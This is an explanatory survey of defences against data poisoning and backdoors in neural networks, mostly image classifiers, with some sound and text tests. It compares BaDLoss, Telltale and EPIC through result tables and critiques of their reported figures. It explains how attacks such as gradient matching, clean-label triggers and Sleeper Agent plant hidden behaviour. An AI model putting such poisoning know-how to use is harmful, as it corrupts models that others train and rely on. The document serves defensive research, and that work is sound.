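Alex and colleagues tuned BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 and used the same settings on the other datasets. The table gives average attack success rates and clean accuracy, in percent. ImageNet-1k is the full ImageNet dataset.

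| Dataset | Share poisoned | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 8 | 81.12 | 7.98 | 91.76 | 88.43 |
| GTSRB | about 10 | 89.24 | 10.29 | 97.09 | 94.75 |
| Imagenette | about 9 | 72.81 | 19.17 | 90.85 | 85.58 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.28 | 88.57 | 15.61 | 57.99 | 54.49 |

BaDLoss therefore cost 3.3 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.3 on GTSRB, 5.3 on Imagenette and 3.5 on ImageNet-1k. (Accuracy on ImageNet-1k is low even without a defence because Alex and colleagues used a small network and deliberately stopped training early to save time.)

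The eight existing defences left average attack success rates of 63.44% on CIFAR-10, 74.83% on GTSRB and 41.74% on Imagenette. Only Causal Backdoor Defense came close to BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, with averages of 15.06% and 9.66%. It first trains a weak network to pick up the backdoors, then trains a second network to be independent of the first. But its clean accuracy on the two datasets was only 70.84% and 71.98%, too low to be of much use.

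The results were closer on Imagenette. Cognitive Distillation, which looks for pictures where a very small region is enough to produce the network's output, left attacks with an average success rate of 24.68%. That is about five points higher than with BaDLoss, but Cognitive Distillation's clean accuracy was 2.5 points better.

BaDLoss performed poorly against the stripes attack on most of the datasets, which the averages don't show. The attack is clean-label, so the network may learn its pictures much as it learns clean ones. With BaDLoss, the attack's success rate fell only from 45.36% to 33.52% on CIFAR-10, from 56.51% to 53.18% on Imagenette and from 68.10% to 46.00% on ImageNet-1k. On GTSRB, though, the success rate of the same kind of attack fell from 49.36% to 1.75%. Alex and colleagues claim a substantial reduction for every attack, which is hard to reconcile with the Imagenette figure.

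The ImageNet-1k result is probably the most impressive, because the attacks together poisoned only about 3,400 pictures. BaDLoss cut the success rate of the patch attack from 91.20% to 2.45%, and those of the dimple pattern and the frequency attack from over 90% to 0.05%. The random noise attack still succeeded 29.50% of the time. This experiment also avoids using a toy dataset, which Abad and colleagues list among the common faults in tests of backdoor defences.

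It still has another fault on their list, static triggers. Each attack adds the same pattern to every picture it poisons, and none is a partial backdoor. Gao and colleagues had found that the average loss curves of poisoned and clean pictures overlapped for a partial backdoor. If the individual trajectories are equally similar, BaDLoss would have little basis for telling the pictures apart.

### How much data the defender has to remove

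The defender chooses what fraction of the examples to remove, because BaDLoss does not determine how many are poisoned. The results depend heavily on this choice. The table gives clean accuracy, then average attack success rate, both in percent, against all the attacks at once.

| Share removed | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.59 / 82.15 | 97.55 / 76.44 |
| 10% | 91.33 / 82.24 | 96.84 / 48.16 |
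| 20% | 90.95 / 60.24 | 97.59 / 35.94 |
| 30% | 89.88 / 33.25 | 96.06 / 24.47 |
| 40% | 88.43 / 11.35 | 94.75 / 10.53 |
| 50% | 85.75 / 6.39 | 91.45 / 4.96 |
| 60% | 81.69 / 7.25 | 89.49 / 0.91 |
| 70% | 80.30 / 5.75 | 87.95 / 1.30 |

About 8% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, so with a perfect ranking, removing 10% would have eliminated every attack. But removing 5% or 10% made no difference to the average attack success rate, which was 81.12% without any defence, so many clean pictures must have ranked above many poisoned ones.

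We can't tell from the success rates exactly how bad the ranking was, because a few dozen leftover pictures can keep a backdoor working. BaDLoss may have caught a good share of the poison when it removed 10% of the data, even though the attacks still worked. The only detection rate Alex and colleagues give is for GTSRB, where removing 40% of the data caught 95.1% of the poisoned pictures. That is much better than the 40% that random removal would catch, but the frequency attack still succeeded 49.32% of the time.

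The attacks on CIFAR-10 failed at different percentages in the table. The single-pixel and frequency attacks had stopped working by 20%. The dimple pattern's success rate fell from 98.82% at 20% to 11.37% at 30%. Between 30% and 40%, the patch's success rate fell from 41.32% to 1.71%, and Narcissus's from 80.11% to 7.81%. Random noise and the stripes lasted longest, still succeeding 29.69% and 33.52% of the time at 40%. Part of this order fits the asymmetry in the distance. The losses on the single-pixel pictures stayed above those on the clean references throughout training, and that attack was one of the first to fail. The patch attack failed later, and the losses on its pictures followed the clean ones fairly closely.

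Removing 40% of CIFAR-10 discards 20,000 pictures to remove about 4,000 poisoned ones, so at least 16,000 of the discarded pictures are clean. On ImageNet-1k, the same setting discards about 480,000 pictures to remove 3,400 poisoned ones.

The large fraction of data that BaDLoss removes also affects its comparison with other defences. Spectral Signatures and the modified ABL each removed 15% of the data and left average attack success rates of 46.36% and 63.87% on CIFAR-10. When BaDLoss removed 20%, it did worse than Spectral Signatures and only slightly better than ABL, so much of its lead on CIFAR-10 may come from removing more data. On GTSRB the advantage looks real, since BaDLoss left a success rate of 48.16% after removing only 10% of the data, compared with 80.79% for Spectral Signatures and 86.20% for ABL. Alex and colleagues did not test the other two methods at 40%.

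They chose 40% based on how often the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded, which a real defender can't measure. The other datasets are a fairer test because the setting carried over unchanged. For practical use, they suggest that the defender decide how much clean accuracy to give up and remove as much data as that allows. The defender can do this with only clean test pictures, but can't be sure that the backdoors are gone.

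At 40% on CIFAR-10, the average success rate is 11.35% in this table but 7.98% in the main results table, although the settings are the same. Nearly all of the gap comes from the random-noise attack, which succeeded 29.69% of the time in this table and 6.16% in the main one. Clean accuracy and the success rates of five of the seven attacks agree to the last digit, so both tables may describe the same trained network, measured twice on the remaining attacks. Alex and colleagues don't explain the difference. The conclusion holds either way because both averages are far below 81.12%, but the 7.98% figure is less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

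Results also varied with the type of network. On CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate was 4.45% with ResNet-18, 16.47% with ResNet-34 and 11.35% with ResNet-50, which are three sizes of the same design. The random-noise attack accounts for much of this variation too, succeeding 3.26% of the time with the smallest network and 77.53% with the middle one. There is no obvious reason why the middle size did worst, so chance probably plays a part. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary considerably even with one type of network, but their tables give only one value for each test.

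### Single attacks and small datasets

BaDLoss also worked well against single attacks on CIFAR-10, where it lowered their average success rate from 79.20% to 4.02%. Average clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.05%, a larger drop than with seven attacks. With less poison in the dataset, more of the discarded 40% is clean. The defender could discard less, but only if they knew in advance to expect a single attack.

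On GTSRB, single attacks succeeded 32.70% of the time on average against BaDLoss, down from 74.41% with no defence. Neural Cleanse, which had failed completely against simultaneous attacks, did much better against single ones, reducing the average to 9.72%. BaDLoss stopped the patch attack almost entirely, but random noise still succeeded 67.26% of the time, the dimple pattern 34.04% and the frequency attack 33.83%. The stripes attack succeeded 60.70% of the time, slightly more than with no defence.

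BaDLoss did better on GTSRB against six attacks together than against the same attacks one at a time. When all six were used together, random noise succeeded 10.32% of the time and the dimple pattern 0.18%. Alex and colleagues note the improvement but don't explain it. The combined attacks may disturb training in a way that pushes the poisoned trajectories further from the clean ones, or a few tests may have happened to go well or badly. It is hard to tell without repeated runs.

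Alex and colleagues conclude that BaDLoss may also be unsuitable for small datasets. The patch survived BaDLoss only on Imagenette, which has only about 9,500 training pictures. Its success rate there was 35.56%, compared with 49.66% for an undefended network. The researchers suspect that loss trajectories vary more when there is less data, which would make clean pictures look less alike. The same variability could make BaDLoss discard clean pictures more often from small classes within a large dataset.

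The method also depends on training with labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns from unlabelled pictures by representing altered copies of the same picture in similar ways. The earlier version of the paper cites evidence that poisoned and clean examples behave much more alike in this kind of training, so Alex and colleagues expected BaDLoss to work far less well. An attacker who knows about the defence could also try to make poisoned examples imitate clean trajectories.

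### Memory and computing time

BaDLoss stores one number per example per epoch. For ImageNet-1k, with 1.2 million pictures and 15 epochs, that is 18 million numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 72 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the pictures need.

Comparing trajectories also takes little compute. BaDLoss calculates each example's distance to 250 references, and each distance involves at most a few dozen numbers. This takes far less arithmetic than training the network on a single picture.

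Nearly all the computing time goes into training. The detection phase adds 30% of the usual number of epochs, plus an extra pass through the data after each one to record the losses. Alex and colleagues estimate that a pass that only computes outputs takes about a third as long as an epoch of training, so detection takes about 40% as long as an ordinary training run. The final network then trains on the 60% of the data that wasn't discarded. If it trains for the usual number of epochs, detection and final training together take roughly as long as one ordinary run.

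Of the competing methods, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need a trained network for detection and then train another. Neural Cleanse takes much more computation because it searches for a trigger for each class separately. In these experiments, its search took as much computation as about 200 epochs of training on the ten-class datasets and about 860 on GTSRB, while BaDLoss's detection phase took 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

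## Telltale: the frequency spectrum of the loss after convergence

Gao and colleagues, who also compared ordinary and partial backdoors, published the detector Telltale in 2025. It uses only the small movements of the loss after the network has more or less finished learning. It discards the early epochs that BaDLoss relies on and, unlike BaDLoss, needs no pictures that someone has checked.

Gao and colleagues designed Telltale for companies such as Appen, which collect data from many contributors and sell it to developers. Such a company wants to clean a dataset once, before selling it. It doesn't know what kind of network its customers will train, or whether they will use the data to sort things into classes or to predict a number. A defence that repairs one particular network or works only with classes is therefore of little use to it. Telltale needs only the loss, which every ordinary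 training run has.

The company may not have a clean reference set either. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the clean-label poison. In the same study, a single poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than chance.

### Why the end of training

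Gao and colleagues' loss curves for ordinary backdoors, partial backdoors and Narcissus had already ruled out a simple rule based on whether the early loss is high or low. The size of the fluctuations could not identify poisoned pictures reliably either, because the loss on those pictures fluctuated more for the partial backdoor than for the ordinary one before about epoch 50, and less afterwards.

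The relative differences between poisoned and clean pictures were larger after convergence, the point at which further training barely improves the network. To show this, Gao and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a white square and plotted each loss trajectory as a point on a plane using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. When they used the full trajectories, the poisoned points lay scattered among the clean ones. Using only the late epochs brought the poisoned points closer together but did not separate them from the clean ones. A Fourier transform of the full trajectories separated most of the poisoned points, and a Fourier transform of only the late epochs separated all of them.

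A defender could instead look at how low the loss is at the end of training, but some clean examples also have very low losses, which was one reason for ABL's first stage. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), most of the examples with the lowest losses are still poisoned, and the paper's method builds on this. It retrains the network on the half of the data with the lowest loss while unlearning the other half, so that even more of the poisoned examples have the lowest losses at the next split. Telltale trains the network only once and tries to get more information from the losses late in training.

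### From late losses to a short code

The defender trains a network in the ordinary way and records the loss on every training example after each epoch. The defender also tracks the validation loss, which is the average loss on examples held out of training. Telltale treats the network as converged once the validation loss changes by less than a small threshold over several epochs in a row. Training then continues for a fixed number of epochs, and Telltale deletes the losses recorded before convergence from each example's trajectory.

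This removes most of the record. In the six main CIFAR-10 experiments, 23 to 35 epochs remained out of 120 (400 for Narcissus).

The second step compresses each shortened trajectory with an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which reads a sequence one value at a time and keeps a running summary. Gao and colleagues train two LSTMs together, an encoder to turn the list of losses into a code and a decoder to rebuild the list from that code. Random jitter is hard to rebuild, so the code should keep mainly the regular features of the trajectory. After training, Telltale discards the decoder and uses only the codes.

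It is not clear how long the codes are. Gao and colleagues mention 30 numbers when they introduce the idea, but a code that long would not shorten a trajectory of 23 or 25 losses.

### What a Fourier transform adds

A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves. For a sequence $z_0, \ldots, z_{N-1}$, it computes

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} z_n\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N},$$

where $k$ is the number of complete cycles the wave makes over the whole sequence. Each $X_k$ is a complex number. Its size $|X_k|$ is the amplitude, which measures how strong that wave is. Its angle is the phase, which records where in its cycle the wave starts. The full set of amplitudes and phases is the spectrum.

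Here are three invented series of losses, each eight epochs long, with their amplitudes.

| Series | Losses | Mean | Amplitudes for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.8 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6, 0.52, 0, 0.22, 0 |
| C | 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6, 0, 0, 0, 0.8 |

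All three have the same mean and spread, so a defender who looked only at those two numbers could not tell them apart. The spectrum separates A from B easily. A flips at every epoch, so its only wave makes four cycles. B drops once, halfway through, so most of its strength is in the slowest wave.

Series C is A shifted by one epoch. If we compare the lists directly, the distance from A is 0.57 to C but only 0.40 to B, so A looks more like B than like its own shifted copy. A and C have identical amplitudes and differ only in the phase of the fastest wave, by half a cycle.

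Separating amplitude from phase is essential. If we left the $X_k$ as complex numbers, the transform would multiply every distance between two sequences by $\sqrt{N}$, and a clustering method with its radius enlarged by the same factor would find the same groups as before the transform. Gao and colleagues compared amplitudes alone, phases alone and both together. Amplitudes did much better than phases, but a noticeable number of poisoned pictures stayed mixed with the clean ones until they used both.

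The example simplifies Telltale, which applies the transform to the LSTM's codes rather than to the losses themselves. The numbers in these codes usually have no natural order, so a "fast wave" in a code doesn't necessarily correspond to a loss that flips quickly from one epoch to the next.

### Grouping the examples without knowing how many groups there are

The last step uses DBSCAN, a widely used clustering method that groups points by how densely they are packed. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A point with enough neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same group, along with any other points within the radius of a core point. The remaining points are outliers.

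Gao and colleagues set the minimum to 4 neighbours and the radius to 5. They say the original DBSCAN paper recommends these values, which is odd for the radius, because the right radius depends on the scale of the data. In Telltale's favour, they apparently kept both values for pictures, sound and text rather than tuning them to each attack.

DBSCAN does not require the number of groups to be set in advance. A clean dataset should form one large group, and a poisoned one should form a large group with the poison outside it. K-means, a common alternative, splits the data into a number of groups that the user chooses. When Gao and colleagues set it to form two groups, it caught 97.12% of the poison in a poisoned dataset, but it also split a clean dataset in two and flagged 50.97% of it. Hierarchical clustering, another standard method, caught all the poison but flagged 42.84% of a clean dataset.

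Without a clean reference set, Telltale has to assume that the large group is the clean one, which is reasonable as long as the attacker controls a small part of the data. It also has to assume that the clean data contains no small, unusual groups, which is less safe. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, found that defences that rely on clusters or other properties of the whole dataset become unreliable when some classes are much larger than others. On a set of handwritten digits, Activation Clustering detected 61.8% of the poison when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, 31.5% when it was 100 times the size, and almost none at 200 times.

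Telltale did well on two unbalanced datasets, but their imbalance was comparatively mild. On GTSRB, whose largest class had nine times as many pictures as its smallest, it detected 99.15% of the poison from a partial backdoor, with a false positive rate of 0.18%. The other was a set of questions whose largest class was about 15 times the size of its smallest.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives Gao and colleagues' main results. They used ResNet-18 for every attack except the partial backdoor, for which they used VGG16. The attack success rate is for the network before any cleaning, and all figures are percentages.

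| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1 | 99.42 | 99.90 | 0.17 |
| Blend | 1 | 99.76 | 99.75 | 0.14 |
| WaNet | 5 | 91.31 | 97.32 | 0.22 |
| ISSBA | 1 | 86.26 | 97.20 | 0.23 |
| Narcissus | 0.05 | 98.02 | about 96 | 0.61 |
| Partial backdoor | 1 | 96.50 | 97.35 | 0.31 |

These are very good figures for a method that starts with no clean data. Han and colleagues note that defences of this kind usually discard large amounts of clean data to catch the poison. Telltale flagged about 84 clean pictures in the BadNets test, whereas BaDLoss discards at least 16,000. Telltale also did better than Confusion Training and ASSET on both Narcissus and a partial backdoor, even though both of those methods had a clean reference set.

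The poisoning rate had little effect on detection. When Gao and colleagues ran BadNets on VGG16 at rates between 0.5% and 5%, the detection rate rose only from 98.30% to 99.45%, and the false positive rate never exceeded 0.22%. Larger networks gave similar results, with detection rates of 98.78% for ResNet-50 and 99.03% for ResNet-152.

The Narcissus result depends on only 25 poisoned pictures. Telltale caught 24 of them, a detection rate of 96%, but it also flagged about 305 clean pictures, so only about 7% of the flagged pictures were poisoned. These false positives hardly matter to someone who just deletes every flagged picture, since 305 pictures are a tiny part of the dataset, but they would matter to a data company that used the flags to decide which contributors to accuse.

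Gao and colleagues found that Telltale missed 67 of the 2,500 WaNet pictures and 14 of the 500 ISSBA ones. The backdoored network did not assign 40 of the 67, or 9 of the 14, to the target class, so it had apparently not learned the attacker's label for them. Gao and colleagues conclude that the missed pictures have no backdoor effect at all, but this can't be true of the other 27 WaNet and 5 ISSBA pictures, which by their own count the network did assign to the target class.

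Similarly, the trained network misclassified about 59% of the clean pictures that Telltale flagged in these two tests. Most of these false alarms were probably exceptions that the network had not fitted by the end of training.

Gao and colleagues did not report results from training a new network on the cleaned data. The backdoors would probably not survive in most cases, because so few poisoned pictures remain. Even the 67 leftover WaNet pictures are unlikely to be enough, since Gao and colleagues could not get a high success rate from WaNet when they poisoned 1% of the data, or 500 pictures. A direct test would still be more convincing, because a few dozen leftover pictures have often kept other backdoors working.

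### Larger datasets, sound, text and ages

On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, Telltale detected 98.42% of the poison from BadNets and 99.75% from Blend, with false positive rates of 0.07% and 0.12%. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 for 30 epochs on ImageNet pictures with a partial backdoor. Telltale detected 98.65% of the poison with a false positive rate of 0.75%, so the late losses seem to be informative even in a short run that starts from a trained network. In another fine-tuning test, with only 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, it detected 99.50% of the poison with a false positive rate of 0.51%.

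Most defences in this family have been tested only on images, so the remaining experiments are more unusual. The table describes each one and gives the results in percent.

| Data and task | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands, 8 classes | Cough mixed into the recording | 3 | 97.32 | 0.13 |
| Spoken digits | One second of random noise | 1 | 94.65 | 0.27 |
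| Film reviews, positive or negative | Misspelled word at the end | 3 | 99.42 | 0.17 |
| Questions, 6 classes | The word "Do" at the start | 1 | 95.44 | 0.38 |
| Photographs of faces, age in years | White square in the corner | 1 | 100 | 0.04 |

The last row is a regression task, in which the network predicts a number instead of choosing a class. Gao and colleagues added the square to 1% of the photographs and changed the recorded age to 50. A method such as Confusion Training, which checks whether the network still predicts the recorded class, does not obviously apply to regression. Telltale needs only the loss, which here measures how far the predicted age is from the recorded one.

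The photograph dataset had 4,113 training images, so only about 41 were poisoned, and the question dataset had about 55 poisoned examples. These tests show that the method can work outside image classification, but each covers a single trigger on a small dataset. The text classifiers were also much smaller and older in design than modern language models.

### Which steps matter

Gao and colleagues removed parts of Telltale one at a time. Using the full trajectory instead of the late epochs clearly worsened the results for all three attacks they tested.

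| Attack | Late epochs only (detection / false positives, %) | Full trajectory (detection / false positives, %) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.90 / 0.17 | 90.21 / 2.13 |
| Partial backdoor | 97.29 / 0.27 | 88.95 / 2.52 |
| Narcissus | 96.00 / 0.61 | 84.00 / 4.34 |

For Narcissus, the drop in detection from 96% to 84% is a difference of three pictures, 21 caught instead of 24. The rise in false positives, from about 305 clean pictures to about 2,170, is better evidence that including the early epochs makes the method worse. A likely reason is that the losses in those epochs are much larger and vary more between clean pictures, which obscures the small differences in later epochs.

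Removing the other steps hurt detection far more. With an ordinary backdoor on 1% of CIFAR-10, removing the Fourier transform lowered the detection rate to 83.30% and raised the false positive rate to 40.10%. Removing the LSTM encoder instead gave rates of 85.17% and 35.30%. Removing both gave 68.50% and 47.12%, not much better than flagging half the dataset at random.

The test without the encoder casts some doubt on the idea that poisoned examples have a distinctive frequency. That version applies the Fourier transform directly to the loss at each epoch, where a frequency has a clear meaning, but it flags more than a third of the clean pictures. Telltale works well only when the transform is applied to the encoder's codes, where the meaning of a frequency is obscure. Combining the encoder with the transform evidently helps, but not necessarily for the reason the analogy with a time signal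 suggests.

The clustering radius may also have affected these tests. Each step changes the scale of the numbers that reach DBSCAN, so a radius of 5 that suits the complete method could be far too large or too small when a step is missing. If Gao and colleagues did not adjust the radius, some of the damage comes from an unsuitable radius rather than the loss of useful information.

### Why would the spectra differ?

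Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the network learns two tasks, the ordinary one and the backdoor, which leave different traces in the loss. They don't derive from this what the spectrum of a poisoned example should look like, or why the difference should persist after the network has learned both tasks, so the case for using the spectrum is empirical.

One plausible explanation is that a small change in the weights that strengthens or weakens the shared shortcut moves the losses of all the poisoned pictures together, while the loss on a clean picture depends more on that picture's content. Poisoned trajectories would then resemble each other more than clean ones do, which fits the dense cluster that Gao and colleagues saw in their plots. No one seems to have tested this explanation, and it fits Narcissus less well because that trigger is entangled with the ordinary features of the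 target class.

A simpler possibility is that the level of the loss explains much of the detector's accuracy. The amplitude for zero cycles is the sum of the sequence, 1.6 for each of the invented series, so the spectrum still contains the average. The loss on Narcissus pictures never fell below the clean loss, so its level alone might separate many of them from clean ones. Rerunning the detector without the zero-cycle term would help settle this, but Gao and colleagues don't report such a test.

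### How far the claims hold

According to the paper's abstract, Telltale had a detection rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61% "in all our evaluations". Several experiments in the same paper fall outside these bounds, though none of their results is bad. The detection rate was 94.65% for spoken digits and 95.44% for the questions, and the false positive rate was 0.75% on ImageNet. The false positive rate was also 1.24% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10. Against Adaptive-Blend, the detection rate was 95.33% and the false positive rate was 1.97%.

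The 95.52% comes from a chart of the Narcissus results, while the text gives 96.00% for what seems to be the same test. With 25 poisoned pictures, 96% is exactly 24 of them, but 95.52% is not a whole number and may be an average over several runs.

Training time is a more practical concern. For Narcissus, Gao and colleagues trained for 400 epochs with only four pictures in each training step, or about five million steps. The automatic rule did not detect convergence until epoch 378, whereas for the other attacks on CIFAR-10 it did so between epochs 86 and 96 of a 120-epoch run. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so they can't easily tell how long to train. Alex and colleagues need only 30 epochs for the detection phase of BaDLoss on the same dataset. The extra time may be acceptable to a company that cleans each dataset once and sells it many times, but less so to a developer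 who wants to train a single network.

Nobody appears to have independently replicated Telltale yet. A committee at NDSS, the conference where Gao and colleagues presented it, checked their code and marked their results as reproduced. The code covers only the partial backdoor on CIFAR-10 and comes with data that Gao and colleagues had already processed. The check therefore supports the steps from the late losses onwards for one attack, but gives little evidence about whether a new training run would produce equally separable losses.

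*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a related method for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters after training to fool the finished model. The method follows an input's loss through the intermediate versions of a network. It reportedly detects more than 97% of adversarial examples across nine datasets of pictures, sound and text, while rejecting 1% of normal inputs. This suggests that loss trajectories are useful for detecting more than one kind of attack, but the paper does not test whether Telltale finds poisoned training data when other researchers use it.

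## EPIC and Memorization Discrepancy: poisoning without a trigger

The defences so far look mainly for backdoors, whose poisoned examples usually share a trigger. Some attacks plant no trigger, so the network has no shortcut to learn unusually early or late. EPIC defends against attackers who want a network trained on a fixed dataset to misclassify one particular image. Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction defends against attackers who want to ruin the accuracy of a model that keeps learning from a live stream of data. Both use how a network changes during training, but neither relies on each example's loss trajectory.

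### An attack on a single picture

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one particular photograph of a frog as a ship. The photograph isn't in the training set, and the attacker won't alter it later. They take 500 correctly labelled pictures of ships (1% of CIFAR-10) and change each pixel slightly, often by at most 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Anyone who inspected these pictures would see ordinary ships. This is called targeted clean-label poisoning. Its attack success rate is the share of trials in which the network gives the chosen picture the attacker's label.

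The attack works through the gradient, which here means the direction and rate at which the loss on an example responds to each weight. Training uses the gradient to decide how to change the weights. If the attacker could add the frog to the training set with the label "ship", its gradient would push the weights straight towards the mistake. But an inspector could spot the false label, so the attacker alters real ships until training on them pushes the weights in the same direction. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, write this requirement as

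$$g(x_t, \text{ship}) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x_i + \delta_i, \text{ship}),$$

where $g(x, y)$ is the gradient of the loss on picture $x$ with label $y$, $x_t$ is the frog, $m$ the number of poisoned pictures, and $\delta_i$ the change to picture $i$. It has to hold throughout training, as the weights $\theta$ change.

An attack called gradient matching optimises the poisoned pictures for this directly. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope do so indirectly, by making a trained network represent the altered ships much as it represents the frog. These two attacks suit transfer learning, in which the defender retrains only the last layer of an already trained network. The gradient of that layer depends on the representation, so similar representations give similar gradients.

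### Why effective poisons become isolated

Yang and colleagues found that many of the poisoned pictures do nothing. They searched combinations of the 500 pictures for the smallest set that still made the attack succeed. For gradient matching on a network trained from scratch, this set contained about 8% of the pictures, or 40. For Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, it contained about 90%. They explain that the gradient of a whole network has so many dimensions that small changes to a picture can rarely make its gradient match a given one. Matching the gradient of a single layer is much easier.

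Early in training, before the attack succeeds, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of ordinary ships and towards the frog's. They also become very different from one another. Yang and colleagues say this is because each poison starts from a different ship and follows its own path.

These gradients can all point partly towards the frog's without resembling each other, because the equation restricts only their average. Suppose 40 gradients of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the frog's and are otherwise unrelated. Any two of them have a similarity of only 0.09, but their average has a similarity of about 0.89 with the frog's gradient because the unrelated parts mostly cancel out.

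The other 460 poisoned pictures can't match the frog's gradient closely, and their gradients stay in larger groups within the ship class. Leaving them in the dataset should do little harm.

Loss is a poor way to find the effective poisons. When Yang and colleagues dropped the pictures with the highest loss, or those on which the network was least confident, they removed more clean pictures than EPIC did and still couldn't eliminate the effective poisons.

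### How EPIC removes isolated pictures

EPIC (Effective Poison Identification) needs no clean reference set and runs during ordinary training. The network first trains on everything for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs. EPIC then examines each class separately and chooses a number of representative pictures, called medoids, so that every picture in the class has a gradient close to that of some medoid. For a set of medoids $S$ with at most $k$ members, it tries to minimise

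$$\sum_{i}\; \min_{j\in S}\; \lVert g_i - g_j\rVert_2,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of picture $i$ and the sum covers every picture in the class.

Finding the best set would take too long, so EPIC adds one medoid at a time, always the one that improves the set most. It then assigns every picture to its nearest medoid and permanently drops any medoid with no other picture assigned to it. Training continues on the remaining pictures, and EPIC repeats the procedure every few epochs.

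For example, six pictures labelled "ship" might have the following gradients, simplified to two dimensions. Three lie close together at (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), two at (1, 0) and (1.1, 0), and one at (0.3, 2). With three medoids, the best choice is one from each group. The medoid at (0.3, 2) has no other pictures assigned to it, so EPIC drops that picture and keeps the other five.

Comparing full gradients would be slow, so EPIC uses only the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which takes little more computation than the loss. In a standard classifier, this gradient depends only on the last layer's weights, the recorded label and the probabilities the network gives to each class. It reflects how wrong the network is about a picture and which classes it confuses the picture with. Pictures the network has learned well have gradients near zero and form a large group.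 A clean but unusual picture of a ship can be as isolated as a poisoned one if the network gets it wrong in a way that few other pictures share.

The number of medoids controls how much EPIC removes. EPIC-0.1 makes 10% of the pictures medoids, so the average group has ten pictures, including the medoid. In EPIC-0.3 the average group has only about three, and more medoids end up alone.

Yang and colleagues also prove that dropping pictures changes training only to a limited extent. Under certain conditions on the loss, they show that after $t$ steps

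$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \le (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) + \frac{\rho\,(2\nabla_{\max} - \rho)}{2\mu},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ a constant that describes how steep the loss is, $\nabla_{\max}$ the largest gradient, and $\rho$ the most that dropping pictures changes the gradient's size. The first term shrinks towards zero, and the second is small if $\rho$ is small. This limits the training loss but doesn't guarantee accuracy on new pictures, or that EPIC removes the poison.

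### The original results

The table gives the attack success rate and then the clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, both in percent. Sleeper Agent does plant a trigger, but it makes its poison by matching gradients, so EPIC applies to it too.

| Attack | Training | No defence | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45 / 94.95 | 1 / 90.26 |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 78.54 / 94.42 | 11.55 / 88.28 |
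| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 86 / 94.69 | 1 / 94.80 |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40 / 94.68 | 0 / 94.81 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning the whole network | 80 / 92.24 | 0 / 92.38 |

EPIC stopped nearly all the attacks, but it lowered accuracy by five or six percentage points when the network trained from scratch. Most of this loss seems avoidable against gradient matching. In a further comparison over the same 200 epochs, EPIC-0.1 reduced the attack success rate to 2.3% with 92.50% accuracy. The stronger setting, EPIC-0.3, reduced it to 0.7%, but with only 87.05% accuracy.

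The strongest competing defence at the time was adversarial poisoning, from *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021). It creates new poison during training and adds it to the training batches, which makes the network less sensitive to poison. In a 40-epoch test against gradient matching, one version of adversarial poisoning reduced the attack's success rate to 1%, and the network's accuracy was 90.67%. The attack's success rate was 2.7% with EPIC-0.1 and 1.3% with EPIC-0.2, and the network's accuracy was 90.92% and 88.95% respectively. Adversarial poisoning did slightly better overall but took about two hours, compared with about 20 minutes for EPIC.

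### Later tests of EPIC

EPIC reduced accuracy much more with small datasets. In the transfer-learning tests above, the last layer trained on all 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, the same data that had trained the rest of the network. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) used a more common setup, with only 50 pictures per class for the last layer and 14% of them poisoned. EPIC stopped every attack, but accuracy fell from 89.45% to between 70% and 74% with the two milder settings, and to between 16% and 33% with EPIC-0.3. Repeatedly dropping isolated pictures from such small classes probably leaves too little to learn from.

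Han and colleagues ran the most recent independent test of EPIC, comparing it with their own detector, SAGE. SAGE checks each picture against about 20 that an expert has verified, including two known to be poisoned. The table shows results, averaged over 20 trials, for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 pictures poisoned by gradient matching. The columns are for changes of up to 8, 16 and 22 brightness steps.

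| | 8 steps | 16 steps | 22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no defence | 75% | 95% | 100% |
| Attack success rate, EPIC | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Pictures EPIC removed | 19,405 | 20,174 | 20,002 |
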